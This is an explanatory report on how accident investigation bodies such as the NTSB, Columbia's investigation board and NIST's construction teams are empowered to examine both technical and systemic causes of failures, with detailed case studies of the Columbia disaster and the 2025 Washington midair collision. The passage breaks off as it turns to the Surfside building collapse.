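# Investigation bodies with authority over technical and systemic causes of failures

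## What do accident investigators mean by technical and systemic causes?

An accident investigation body is a public organisation that works out why an aircraft crashed, a train derailed, a building fell or some other engineered system failed, and proposes changes to stop it happening again. The best-known examples work in transport, among them the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Such a body can investigate what broke, and also why the company that ran the system and the regulator that supervised the company let it break. How far it may investigate the company and the regulator depends on the law, which differs between countries and industries. Legislators considering an investigation body for failures of advanced AI systems also have to decide how far it may go.

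The *technical cause* of a failure is the physical, software or design fault, or the immediate action, that produced it. A *systemic cause* is a condition in management, incentives, supervision, rules or regulation that allowed the technical cause to arise or go uncorrected. For example, a weld might crack on a bridge whose owner had halved inspections to save money, with the regulator's consent. The crack is the technical cause, and the halved inspections and the regulator's consent are systemic causes.

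Aviation has the most widely used formal vocabulary, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil flight. Its definitions appear in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations. Causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. A *contributing factor* is one without which the accident would have been less likely or its consequences less severe. Neither term implies fault or liability. Systemic conditions tend to fit the looser definition of a contributing factor better, because investigators can't show that a budget cut led to a crash in the way they can show that a crack did. An Annex 13 report may use either term or both, and IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance* lists "deeper systemic" causes and factors among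 the proper contents of such a report. The NTSB instead votes on a formal statement of *probable cause*.

### Safety investigations and other proceedings

A *safety investigation* is an inquiry meant to prevent accidents from recurring, not to assign blame or legal liability. ICAO (2015), the UN's civil aviation agency, makes prevention the sole objective in its manual for investigators and keeps any proceedings over blame separate. The same accident can lead to several such proceedings at once, often involving the same wreckage and witnesses.

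| Proceeding | Purpose | Typical powers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | Prevent a recurrence | Access to the site, evidence, documents and witnesses, often with confidentiality for witnesses | Public report with findings, causes and recommendations |
| Criminal inquiry | Establish whether someone committed an offence | Search, seizure and arrest, with protections for suspects | Charges, then conviction or acquittal |
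| Regulator's enforcement case | Establish whether a company or licence holder broke the rules | Inspections and demands for information | Fines, orders, loss of a licence |
| Civil suit | Compensate for a loss | Exchange of evidence between the parties under a court's control | Damages, a court order or a settlement |
| Public inquiry | Give the public an account of a serious failure, within terms that a government sets | Often sworn testimony in open hearings | Public report, usually with recommendations |

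A witness who expects a prosecution has good reason to say little. Many countries therefore have an *inadmissibility rule*, which keeps an investigation's report or its protected evidence out of liability proceedings.

Other parts of the law set out what the investigator can do. The *mandate* defines what the body is to investigate and determine. The *trigger* is the legal test for whether an event may or must be investigated. *Compulsory powers* let investigators enter premises, preserve and take evidence, and require documents and testimony. After investigating, the body can issue a *safety recommendation*, a published proposal for change that the recipient can usually reject but must often, by law, answer. For aviation, Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* gives 30 days for a preliminary report and a target of 12 months for the final one.

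### The loss of Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas, 16 minutes before it was due to land. All seven astronauts died. Within two hours NASA, the US space agency, had activated an outside board under a retired admiral, Harold Gehman. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) stated the physical cause and the organisational cause separately, which makes the case useful for seeing how the two relate.

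The physical sequence began 81.7 seconds after launch on January 16, when a large piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank. A fifth of a second later, it hit the front edge of the left wing near one of the carbon panels that shield the wing from heat. The strike opened a breach, which had no apparent effect for 16 days because the wing needs its shield only during re-entry. Then air probably hotter than 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit entered through the hole and melted the aluminium structure until the wing failed. Five independent lines of analysis (aerodynamics, heat, the timing of sensor readings, the debris and the images) led the Board to this account. It also ran impact tests and examined more than 3,000 elements of a fault tree, a diagram of every fault that might have destroyed the orbiter.

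Ground staff had seen the strike on film the day after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests from analysts and engineers for pictures of the wing in orbit, and eight missed opportunities to learn more. On the seventh day a shuttle manager telephoned the Department of Defense, whose representative began to identify suitable equipment. The chair of the Mission Management Team, the group that ran the flight, had the effort called off. The engineers then had to estimate the damage with Crater, a mathematical tool designed for much smaller debris. It predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat tiles. The engineers discounted the result, partly because they thought the tool exaggerated, and managers heard that there was no "safety-of-flight issue". Engineers usually had to prove that a shuttle was safe, but managers now wanted proof that it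 was unsafe before they would seek pictures, and the engineers had little hope of proving that without them.

The Board found that a deadline lay behind these decisions. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004, to win back the confidence of the White House and Congress. By late summer 2002, meeting that date required preparing and launching ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster rocket on another flight. For the first time, the programme did not classify a known loss of this foam as an in-flight anomaly. Instead, it assigned someone to find the cause and let the deadline for that work slip until after Columbia's launch.

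Senior managers told the Board that there had been no schedule pressure, while the workforce described a good deal of it. To settle this, the Board looked at the monthly briefings to NASA's head. Typically, more than half of the slides on the station launch dealt with the remaining days of schedule margin, and the Board sided with the workforce. It was more careful about whether the pressure had affected decisions, and wrote only that the launch date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam.

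Safety staff, whose job was to object, attended the relevant meetings but, in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's judgement, were passive. This was partly because shuttle managers bought safety services from NASA's centres, so the programme paid the people who checked it. The board recounts that the commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster had called for an independent safety office, and that Congress's auditors had warned in 1990 that safety offices at the field centres drew most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. NASA never centralised the funding. At the Johnson Space Center, one official held safety roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters, and in one review had to assess his own work. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld are harsher in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, writing that the safety programme NASA built after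 the 1967 Apollo fire had kept its name while most of its important functions had disappeared or passed to contractors.

The Board found that management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam. Warwick, reporting for Flightglobal, counted 29 recommendations, 15 of which had to be in place before the shuttle flew again. But those 15 mostly concerned the physical cause: reducing foam loss, improving launch cameras, and inspecting and repairing the shuttle in orbit. Most of the organisational changes were among the longer-term recommendations for "continuing to fly". Hardware fixes may have become the condition for flying because an outsider can check a foam repair before a launch, but not an independent safety culture. NASA (2004) accepted both causal statements and committed to following all the recommendations.

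The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was an improvised institution. Its first charter came from NASA's contingency plan, and the members thought it left them too close to the agency. Representative Sherwood Boehlert said at a congressional hearing that the wording did not guarantee their independence, SpaceNews reported. A new charter gave the Board its own staff, budget and records. The version that SpaceRef (2003) published let the Board take testimony and impound equipment and records, and required every part of NASA to cooperate. The Board chose to run a safety investigation, with confidential and unsworn witness statements. It left questions of personal responsibility to NASA and Congress, and promised to tell them if it found evidence of crime or wilful negligence.

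### Three models of how accidents happen

The Board's approach drew on decades of theory about why a broken part is seldom enough to explain an accident. Most of the concepts that investigators now use come from three authors.

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, studied dormant errors. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) argues that disasters in well-defended technologies need many factors to coincide, each necessary and none sufficient. People far from the controls make many of the decisive errors, long before anyone could recognise an emergency. Reason called these latent failures, and later latent conditions. The way NASA funded safety is a good example. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts a person approach, which blames individuals for inattention or carelessness, with a system approach, which looks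 at the conditions they work in and the defences around them. An employer who dismisses a careless operator leaves the same conditions for the next one. The idea has also been used well outside engineering. The UK public inquiry into the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software took Reason's 1990 article into evidence.

Jens Rasmussen, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), described where an investigator should look, which Reason's account does not. He described the control of risk as a stack of levels, with legislators at the top, then managers and work planners, and system operators at the bottom. Competition, new technology and changing regulation put the whole stack under stress. Read's later version, in *Why do work systems fail*, puts regulators, industry associations and courts on their own level between government and companies. In this model, the regulator is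 a possible source of an accident and so a possible subject of the investigation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reasoned similarly when it traced the flawed decisions of January 2003 through NASA's structure and culture to earlier choices by the White House, Congress and the agency's leaders.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started from a different problem. The trade magazine Control quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because components that each work as designed interact badly. An investigator who looks only for a broken part will then find none. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* therefore uses systems theory to treat safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process to keep it within safe limits.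 It chooses its actions using a model of the process's current state, and feedback keeps that model accurate. An accident happens when the right action is not taken, often because the controller's model no longer matches the facts. Each controller is in turn controlled by others, up to the level of government. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues add that pressure can degrade the whole structure over time.

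The Board did not use Leveson's scheme, but its findings fit into it easily.

| Controller | Action open to it | Feedback it received | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Management Team | Order pictures of the wing; plan for a repair, a rescue or a damaged re-entry | A spoken summary of the engineers' damage estimate | Pictures, the uncertainties in the estimate, direct contact with the engineers |
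| Shuttle programme managers | Hold flights until engineers had explained the foam loss | Reports of foam loss on earlier flights | An adequate analysis of trends; an answer on the October 2002 loss before the next launch |
| NASA's safety offices | Challenge a decision to fly | Seats at the meetings, and other people's analysis | Independent funding, analysts of their own, independent authority to halt a mission |
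| NASA headquarters | Set budgets and launch dates | Days of schedule margin, every month | A combined picture of risk across the whole shuttle |

In the first row, the managers believed that foam strikes were a maintenance problem, and they never received the feedback that could have corrected this belief. Repairing the foam would not close any of the gaps in the last column.

None of this proves that the models are right. They are ways of organising evidence, and an investigator who applies one to an accident is likely to find what it describes. The Columbia report may have this problem. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Diane Vaughan largely wrote the report's chapter comparing Columbia with Challenger. Vaughan, a sociologist, had coined "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of faults as normal, to explain Challenger, so the chapter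 is weak as independent support for her theory. But the funding arrangements, the schedule charts and the refused requests for pictures are on record and do not depend on it.

### Where an investigation should stop

All three models give investigators reasons to look further back but no reason to stop. In the Columbia accident, the chain of causes runs from the foam to the managers who had grown used to losing it, and then to a launch date. That date came from a plan to restore the space station's reputation and a cost-saving limit of four station flights a year. Further back, the shuttle itself was a compromise that NASA accepted to get approval from the Nixon administration on a fixed budget. Each step plausibly passes Annex 13's test for a contributing factor, because the accident would have been less likely without it, and many earlier steps presumably would too.

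Investigators stop too soon more often than they go too far. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board complained that many inquiries identify only the "widget that broke" and the person closest to it, and end with the widget fixed and the person retrained or replaced. The MIT OpenCourseWare teaching notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call the appeal of this approach "root cause seduction", because finding a single cause gives an illusion of control while the same accident happens again. Some critics would stop looking for root causes altogether. Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) criticizes official guidance that compares root causes to the roots of weeds, and argues that the comparison is dangerously wrong about how complex systems fail. But investigators who accept this criticism still have to finish a report, and the further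 back they trace causes, the harder it is to test their findings and to name anyone who could act on them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, chaired by Gehman, decided for itself how far to trace the causes of the accident. It went as far as Congress and the White House, and said it was not convinced that they had given NASA the money and support to fly safely. It described what a safer organisation would look like without designing one, and offered no view on what vehicle should replace the shuttle. The board could set its own scope because congressional committees had asked for a broad review and NASA's head had authorised it to pursue "whatever avenue you deem appropriate". A permanent body will investigate companies and regulators that would rather it stopped earlier, so it cannot count on being given such broad authority each time. Its mandate has to specify in advance whether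 the inquiry ends at the machine, the operator, the company's management or the regulator.

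## How do transport investigators get authority over both kinds of cause?

Transport law gives investigators a purpose, a position outside the regulator, and access to people and records, and mostly leaves them to decide how deep the inquiry goes. An accident board that finds a misleading altimeter can therefore choose whether to also investigate the office that drew the flight route.

### Annex 13 and the European regulation

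Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention binds governments, not companies. Member countries must investigate accidents to civil aircraft on their territory and notify ICAO where their own rules differ from the annex's standards. The investigating authority must be independent of the national aviation regulator and has "unrestricted authority" over the conduct of the inquiry.

Making prevention the sole objective also widens the inquiry, because any condition that could cause another accident becomes relevant, whoever is responsible for it. Annex 13 counts omissions as causes, so a regulator's failure to review a route can be a cause in the same sense as a pilot's wrong turn.

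The most explicit wording is in an appendix on the format of the final report. The heading "organizational and management information" covers organisations that influenced the operation of the aircraft, such as the operator, the air traffic services and the regulatory authority. The suggested contents include their resources, economic status and management policies. The report's conclusions should list both the immediate and the deeper systemic causes. This format prompts investigators to look at management and regulators, but it can't ensure that they look closely, because a report with only two thin paragraphs under the heading would still follow it.

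Annex 13 also depends on national law, since a treaty standard does not by itself let anyone enter a factory or demand an airline's files. In the European Union, Regulation 996/2010 provides this legal authority and applies directly in every member state. It repeats Annex 13's stated purpose and definition of causes almost word for word. Each state must have a permanent investigation authority that is functionally independent of the aviation regulator and takes instructions from nobody.

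Article 5 comes closest to a legal rule on how far an investigation should go. It lets the authority decide, taking into account the safety lessons it expects to draw. Article 11 gives investigators immediate access to the site, control of the flight recorders and the right to question witnesses, even when a prosecutor is working on the same accident. They also get free access to relevant records, including those held by the airline, the manufacturer, the civil aviation authorities and the EU's aviation safety agency. Anyone who receives a recommendation has 90 days to report what they will do or explain why they will do nothing. The investigators then have 60 days to say whether they consider the answer adequate.

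### The NTSB's statute

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, and made it independent through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. Congress reasoned in the Act that the Board might have to criticise other federal agencies, and could do so properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" from them. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists evaluating the effectiveness of other transport safety agencies among the powers the Board gained when it separated from the department.

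The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) now operates under chapter 11 of title 49 of the US Code. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, with no more than three from one political party. The Board must establish the facts, circumstances and "cause or probable cause" of each accident it investigates. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the Board investigates every civil aviation accident but only certain defined accidents in other modes of transport. It can also investigate any other transport accident that it considers catastrophic, that involves recurring problems, or whose investigation would serve its statutory purposes. It used its highway powers to investigate the collapse of a pedestrian bridge in Florida in 2018. Under a separate provision, it investigates collisions between civil and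 military aircraft, and the military takes part.

Section 1113 lets the Board hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. Section 1134 lets its staff enter property where an accident happened and inspect any related record, process, control or facility. The Board's aviation investigations take priority over those of other agencies, unless the attorney general finds signs of an intentional crime. Other agencies may take part in the fact-finding but not in the decision on probable cause.

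The chapter does not mention systemic causes or define probable cause. The Board could end its inquiry at the pilot's error and still meet the statute's requirements. It goes further partly out of habit and conviction. In a statement attached to the Washington report discussed below, Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the Board, wrote that it could always focus on the last moments before an accident, and she cited Reason and Leveson to explain why it doesn't. So the members in office decide whether to investigate systemic causes, which the statute permits but does not require.

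Section 1154 bars the use of any part of a Board report as evidence in a civil action for damages, but it does not mention criminal trials. The Board's regulations distinguish its own report, which contains the analysis and the probable cause, from its investigators' factual reports, which litigants may use. Juries can therefore hear the facts without the Board's opinion of them.

The other is the duty to reply. Section 1135 gives the secretary of transportation 90 days to answer a recommendation in writing, with either a timetable for adopting it or reasons for refusing. This duty covers the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the department, but not the Army, an airline or a manufacturer.

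The Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003 set up Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch for one industry, whereas some countries have a single board for several. The Branch must not consider blame, but it may report a cause even if readers are likely to infer blame from it.

| | EU Regulation 996/2010 | NTSB statute | UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must investigate | Accidents and serious incidents to most civil aircraft | Every civil aviation accident; defined or selected accidents in other modes | Serious rail accidents, such as a fatal derailment or collision |
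| Position | National body, functionally independent of the regulator | Federal agency outside the transport department | Independent branch inside the transport department |
| Access | Site, recorders, witnesses, and the records of companies and regulators | Subpoenas, sworn testimony, entry and inspection | Entry to railway property, seizure of evidence, compulsory answers and records |
| Reply to a recommendation | Any recipient, within 90 days | Secretary of transportation, within 90 days | Rail regulator reports on action taken, within 12 months |

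The Branch normally sends its recommendations to the rail regulator, which must consider them and ensure that companies act where appropriate. If a company refuses, the regulator can use its own enforcement powers. The Branch's recommendations can therefore carry more force than the NTSB's, but the regulator decides which ones deserve enforcement.

### How the NTSB runs an investigation

The Washington collision shows the procedure from beginning to end. At 8:48 pm on January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the agency received notice about 12 minutes later. Its go-team, the specialists who travel to a major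 accident, responded the next day. The NTSB divided the work among 14 groups. Most covered hardware or people, such as engines, flight recorders and medical evidence, but one covered only safety data, meaning the records of earlier close calls.

Under the *party system*, the investigator in charge gives party status to organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved and that can supply technical knowledge. Only the FAA takes part by right. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers. Their engineers and pilots work in the groups, check the factual record and can submit proposed findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis. This case had 13 parties, including the FAA, the Army, the airline, the helicopter's maker Sikorsky, and the unions for pilots and air traffic controllers.

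The Board can issue recommendations before an investigation ends. On March 11, 2025, it issued two urgent recommendations to the FAA, one to close a stretch of helicopter route whenever aircraft were using a certain runway, and one to provide an alternative route. The FAA had already restricted the airspace, and three days after the recommendations it removed that stretch of route from its charts. The NTSB classed the first recommendation as "Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action". That summer, the Board held a three-day public hearing with sworn testimony from the FAA, the Army and others.

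The evidence goes into a public docket, so anyone can check the Board's reasoning against it. In this case the docket ran to more than 19,000 pages. Staff then draft the report, and the members vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations in an open meeting. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, they met on January 27, 2026, just under a year after the accident, and approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Staff then track each recommendation and grade the recipient's response until they close it as acceptable or unacceptable.

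### What the Board found about the Washington collision

The jet was approaching from the south to land on runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33. The approach to runway 33 crosses the river close to Helicopter Route 4, which the Black Hawk was following. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to runway 33, but the crew did not hear the word "circling" because of poor reception. The instructor pilot reported the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes a pilot responsible for seeing and avoiding another aircraft. The controller agreed. NTSB investigators concluded that the instructor had probably identified the wrong aircraft among several points of light ahead.

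Twenty seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The helicopter was about 100 feet higher than its altimeter probably showed, which put it above the route's maximum altitude. The jet's crew saw it about a second before the collision. The jet's collision-avoidance system had given a traffic warning but no instruction to manoeuvre, because it suppresses such instructions near the ground.

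The Board found that neither aircraft had a mechanical failure that mattered, the weather was clear, and the pilots were unlikely to have been tired. The tower had enough controllers to give helicopters their own, but the supervisor had left the two positions combined. The altimeter was within its permitted error, and the jet's warning system worked as designed. An investigator looking for a broken part would have found only a microphone switch, which makes this close to the kind of accident Leveson describes.

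For most of what went wrong that night, the NTSB identified a condition at the FAA, in the Army or in both.

| On the night | Condition at the FAA | Condition in the Army |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter above the route's maximum altitude | Route altitudes too low for altimeter error; no evidence of the required annual chart reviews | Pilots not told how errors could add up; no flight-data programme to reveal routine breaches |
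| Helicopter crew relied on seeing the jet | Visual separation had become the main way of keeping helicopters and airliners apart | No documented training on the airport's airliner traffic |
| One controller handled helicopters and airliners and gave no safety alert | No risk-assessment tool for supervisors; no limit on their time on duty without a break | None identified |
| Neither crew got an adequate electronic warning | No requirement for cockpit displays of nearby traffic | No integrated traffic-warning system on the helicopter |

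The harshest findings concern the FAA, which regulates aviation and also runs air traffic control through its Air Traffic Organization, making it both regulator and operator in this case. Before the accident, several sets of data had indicated the risk of a collision, and controllers had repeatedly raised concerns. The FAA had also dropped a rule requiring the tower's supervisors to log the time and reason for combining positions. The Board also found that managers had eroded the Air Traffic Organization's safety culture, and that the decision not to test the controllers for alcohol violated federal requirements.

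The Board found that the Army took risks more out of ignorance than by deliberate choice. Army helicopters regularly flew above the permitted altitude near the airport, but the Army didn't know because it wasn't monitoring flight data. Its pilots seldom used the system for reporting close calls.

The Board's probable cause begins with the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and data or act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. It then lists the helicopter crew's ineffective use of visual separation, followed by the tower team's overload and the Army's failure to explain altimeter error to pilots. The Board thus included several systemic conditions in the probable cause itself. It listed the Army's unfinished safety management system, the airport's crowded schedule and the poor sharing of data among the contributing factors.

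Technical work still matters to a systemic inquiry, as one finding shows. Investigators found that the helicopter's transponder was on, but wrong settings from its installation stopped it from transmitting ADS-B Out, a signal that broadcasts an aircraft's position. KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* attributes the missing signal to security concerns. Investigators also found that the missing signal, which many people took for a major cause, hadn't contributed to the collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet had no equipment to receive the signal. The settings were still worth correcting, and the Army has since inspected and reconfigured 3,585 helicopters, according to Funk's (2026) Associated Press report, *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision*.

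The Army also investigated the accident, so the civilian investigation can be roughly compared with an insider's account. The Army finished in May 2026 and published a redacted report in October, after months of pressure from the victims' families. The general who wrote it described breakdowns at every level but singled out the two broken radio transmissions. He also found some fault with the Army. Military Times' *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision* (2026) reports that crews had failed to fly their minimum hours, and that a working group with the FAA had not discussed near misses. Still, Funk describes the civilian investigation as broader, with more weight on the FAA's missed warnings and the military's weak safety culture. The Army's narrower remit, rather than self-protection, may explain some of the difference, but the report's emphasis is what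 one would expect from an organisation investigating itself.

### Conflicts of interest and capacity

Under the party system, companies likely to be sued over a crash help to investigate it. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a review of the NTSB's aviation work by the research institute RAND, warned that this creates an inherent conflict of interest and called for the Board to draw more on outside experts. The Board's main sanction is to restrict or remove a party. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information in the investigation of a door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet, because the company had shared unpublished details with journalists. Tesla lost its party status in 2018 during one of the Board's automated-vehicle investigations.

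In the Washington case, the FAA was a party to an investigation of its own conduct, and the probable cause still listed the FAA first. It probably helped that the parties had opposed interests. The controllers' union, the airline and the Army each had reason to correct a version of the facts that suited someone else, and much of the evidence came from recorders and government data. The risk that a party will skew the findings is greater where only the manufacturer understands its product.

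Capacity may be a bigger problem. The NTSB handles more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year and supports about 450 foreign investigations, but departures and a federal hiring freeze cut its staff from 445 in fiscal 2024 to 416 on September 30, 2025. The budget request for fiscal 2027 is $187 million, of which $42 million would pay for moving the headquarters. The remaining $145 million equals the current budget and would fund 445 full-time posts.

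The NTSB therefore has to ration its investigators' time. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts 1,436 completed reports, 18% more than in 2024, but the agency's investigators travelled to only 242 domestic events. A 20-page appendix lists investigations the agency did not complete, most of them on the railways and some of them required by law. The Washington inquiry took priority and finished on time despite the longest government shutdown in US history. A systemic inquiry of that depth needs dozens of specialists for a year, and a less prominent accident is unlikely to get them.

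### Recommendations that nobody has to accept

The NTSB can't regulate equipment or penalise anyone for ignoring its recommendations. It has long said that recipients eventually adopt about 80% of them, but that average combines changes to a training manual with changes to a national fleet. Homendy's statement describes a less favourable sample of 40 recommendations, which the Board issued after airline crashes in 2001 and 2009. The Board closed 13 of those addressed to the FAA after judging the agency's response unacceptable.

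Responses to the Washington report have been uneven. Funk reported that by October 2026 the Board was pleased with the Army's progress on seven of its eight recommendations, while the FAA had failed to implement roughly a third of those it received. The FAA has a statutory duty to reply and the Army does not, so that duty can't explain the difference. The content of the recommendations probably matters more. The Army's are mostly about training, inspections and monitoring, which a commander can order. The FAA's 33 include new rules for airlines, which involve costs and a long legal procedure. The Board also addressed recommendations to the FAA's parent, the transportation department, asking it to convene an independent panel on the FAA's safety culture and asking the department's inspector general to audit the FAA's safety management.

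The fiercest dispute has been over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the position signals of other aircraft and displays them in the cockpit. Since 2008, the Board has recommended making it compulsory, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. In a simulation of the collision published by the NTSB (2026), the equipment would have given the jet's crew spoken warnings 59 and 35 seconds before impact.

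J. Todd Inman, a Board member who supports the technology, described the difficulties in his own statement on the report: about 5,500 commercial aircraft need to be equipped, many of the older ones have no suitable system available, and attackers can jam or fake the signals. Congress ordered the FAA in 2012 to develop a requirement for ADS-B In, and repealed the order in 2018. Railways needed until 2020 to install automatic train-stopping equipment that Congress had mandated in 2008. These difficulties are the best argument for leaving recommendations voluntary, because an investigator studies one accident closely and doesn't have to weigh the cost across an industry or work out the timetable.

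The FAA was unwilling to act, so the matter went to Congress. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031, and the Pentagon endorsed it in December 2025. Days before the House voted in February, the Pentagon withdrew its support over costs and operational security. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that the bill then fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure.

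House committee leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act, which they presented as a response to all 50 recommendations. The Board publicly disagreed, and in a February 26 letter Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) told the committees that the bill fell short on many of the recommendations, including ADS-B In, and that they couldn't support it. The Board published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its own recommendations the same day.

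This partly worked. The committee leaders met the agency over several weeks, took its technical advice and rewrote the bill. The NTSB then confirmed in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new text would require actions that, "when completed", would address its recommendations. The committee on transportation approved the bill 62–0, and the House passed it 396–10 in April. The Board had no vote or veto, but a bill presented as carrying out its recommendations was hard to defend while the Board said it did not.

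But its approval did not settle the argument. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* explains that the revised bill let some aircraft comply with portable receivers, and that the airline pilots' union refused to support it without a full system for commercial aircraft. The victims' families objected that the bill relied on technology that wasn't ready to install, so airlines would ask for waivers. The senators behind the ROTOR Act thought the revised bill's requirement was unclear. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the Board was still pressing the two chambers to reconcile their bills in July.

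On November 17, 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that must broadcast their position in busy airspace. Walsh (2026) noted in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that the rules for military aircraft were still under negotiation, although one of the two aircraft in the accident was an Army helicopter. Cruz expected Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, but it had not done so as of early December.

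The Army had planned to resume helicopter training near the airport in December. It postponed the flights after lawmakers and the NTSB objected, and an official now mentions January as the date for resuming them, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The FAA will conduct a safety review once the Army files a formal request. Homendy has promised to examine the request too, but the FAA will decide.

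## Who investigates when a building or bridge fails?

Construction has no counterpart to Annex 13, and until 2002 no US federal agency was mainly responsible for investigating building failures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Surfside Building Collapse* (2021), policymakers recognised this gap after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act to fill it. The Act lets the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Department of Commerce, send a team of experts to a building failure that killed many people or could have.

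NIST's *What is the National Construction Safety Team (NCST) Act?* explains that Congress modelled the teams' authority on the NTSB's. However, the teams' mandate follows the NTSB's less closely than their powers do. The NTSB must establish the "cause or probable cause" of an accident, while a construction safety team must establish the "likely technical cause or causes" of a building failure, under the text in the U.S. Code (2008). The team also evaluates only the technical aspects of evacuation and emergency response. It then recommends research and improvements to building standards, codes and practices.

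### Wide powers and a narrow duty

A team may enter the property, test and remove materials, and inspect any related records, including those on design, construction and maintenance. NIST's director can hold hearings, take sworn testimony and issue subpoenas, as the NTSB can. The team's work takes priority over other federal inquiries, except those of the NTSB and, if the attorney general sees signs of a crime, those of law enforcement. A team could therefore probably obtain the minutes of a condominium board that had postponed repairs, but the team would have no duty to explain why the board did so.

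The inadmissibility rule, in an older section of the U.S. Code, bars anyone from using any part of a team's report in a suit for damages arising from the matters it covers. The same section lets NIST investigate "the causes of structural failures" in any structure that the public uses. This mandate is worded more broadly than NIST's other one because it omits the word "technical", but it is weaker because it doesn't include the power to issue subpoenas.

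NIST can't require anyone to adopt a building code. It promotes its recommendations to the states, cities and professional bodies that write and adopt codes, but the Act doesn't require them to reply. NIST reports to Congress each year on progress.

NIST reads the mandate narrowly, and describes its role as excluding any decision on whether someone committed a crime, broke a federal, state or local rule, or was culpable. Its expert advisory committee goes further in its report to Congress, where NCSTAC (2025) described the law as restricting teams to technical factors and explicitly prohibiting them from determining responsibility. The restriction to technical factors follows from the Act's wording, but the 2008 text does not explicitly prohibit determining responsibility. A team could also examine organisations without determining legal responsibility, as the Columbia board did. If NIST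 takes its rule against blame to rule out organisational causes, it excludes more than the rule requires.

### From the World Trade Center to Surfside

In the 24 years since the Act, NIST has completed three investigations under it and started two more. One completed investigation covered the World Trade Center, with reports on the twin towers in 2005 and on a third tower, Building 7, in 2008. The other two covered a 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, where 100 people died, and the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri. NIST opened its study of Hurricane Maria's effects on Puerto Rico in February 2018 and has not yet published the final report.

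A technical mandate works well for a tornado. The Joplin team recommended building standards for tornado winds, and NIST then led the work on hazard maps for them. According to NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Act Annual Report Fiscal Year (FY) 2025*, the main American standard for structural loads adopted those maps in 2022 and now requires designers of certain buildings to allow for tornadoes. The nightclub case shows that the mandate is somewhat flexible. Because a team may recommend changes to "practices", NIST could urge states and cities to inspect nightclubs more rigorously and to employ enough inspectors.

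The Act authorises NIST's director to establish an investigation team but doesn't require it. One of NIST's criteria is whether an investigation is likely to produce significant new knowledge or recommendations for building codes. A building that fell because its owner and the local inspectors ignored well-known rules might score badly on that criterion, since the code would need no change. In fiscal 2025, NIST scored 14 events, including earthquakes and one structural failure, and sent a preliminary mission to one, the Los Angeles wildfires. It then declined to open a full investigation because it lacked the resources.

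### Champlain Towers South

Champlain Towers South was a 12-storey condominium building with 136 units in Surfside, Florida. Shortly after 1 a.m. on June 24, 2021, its pool deck fell into the garage, and minutes later more than half of the tower collapsed. Ninety-eight people died. No storm or explosion had preceded the collapse, and the building had stood for 40 years. Six days later, NIST established a team to investigate.

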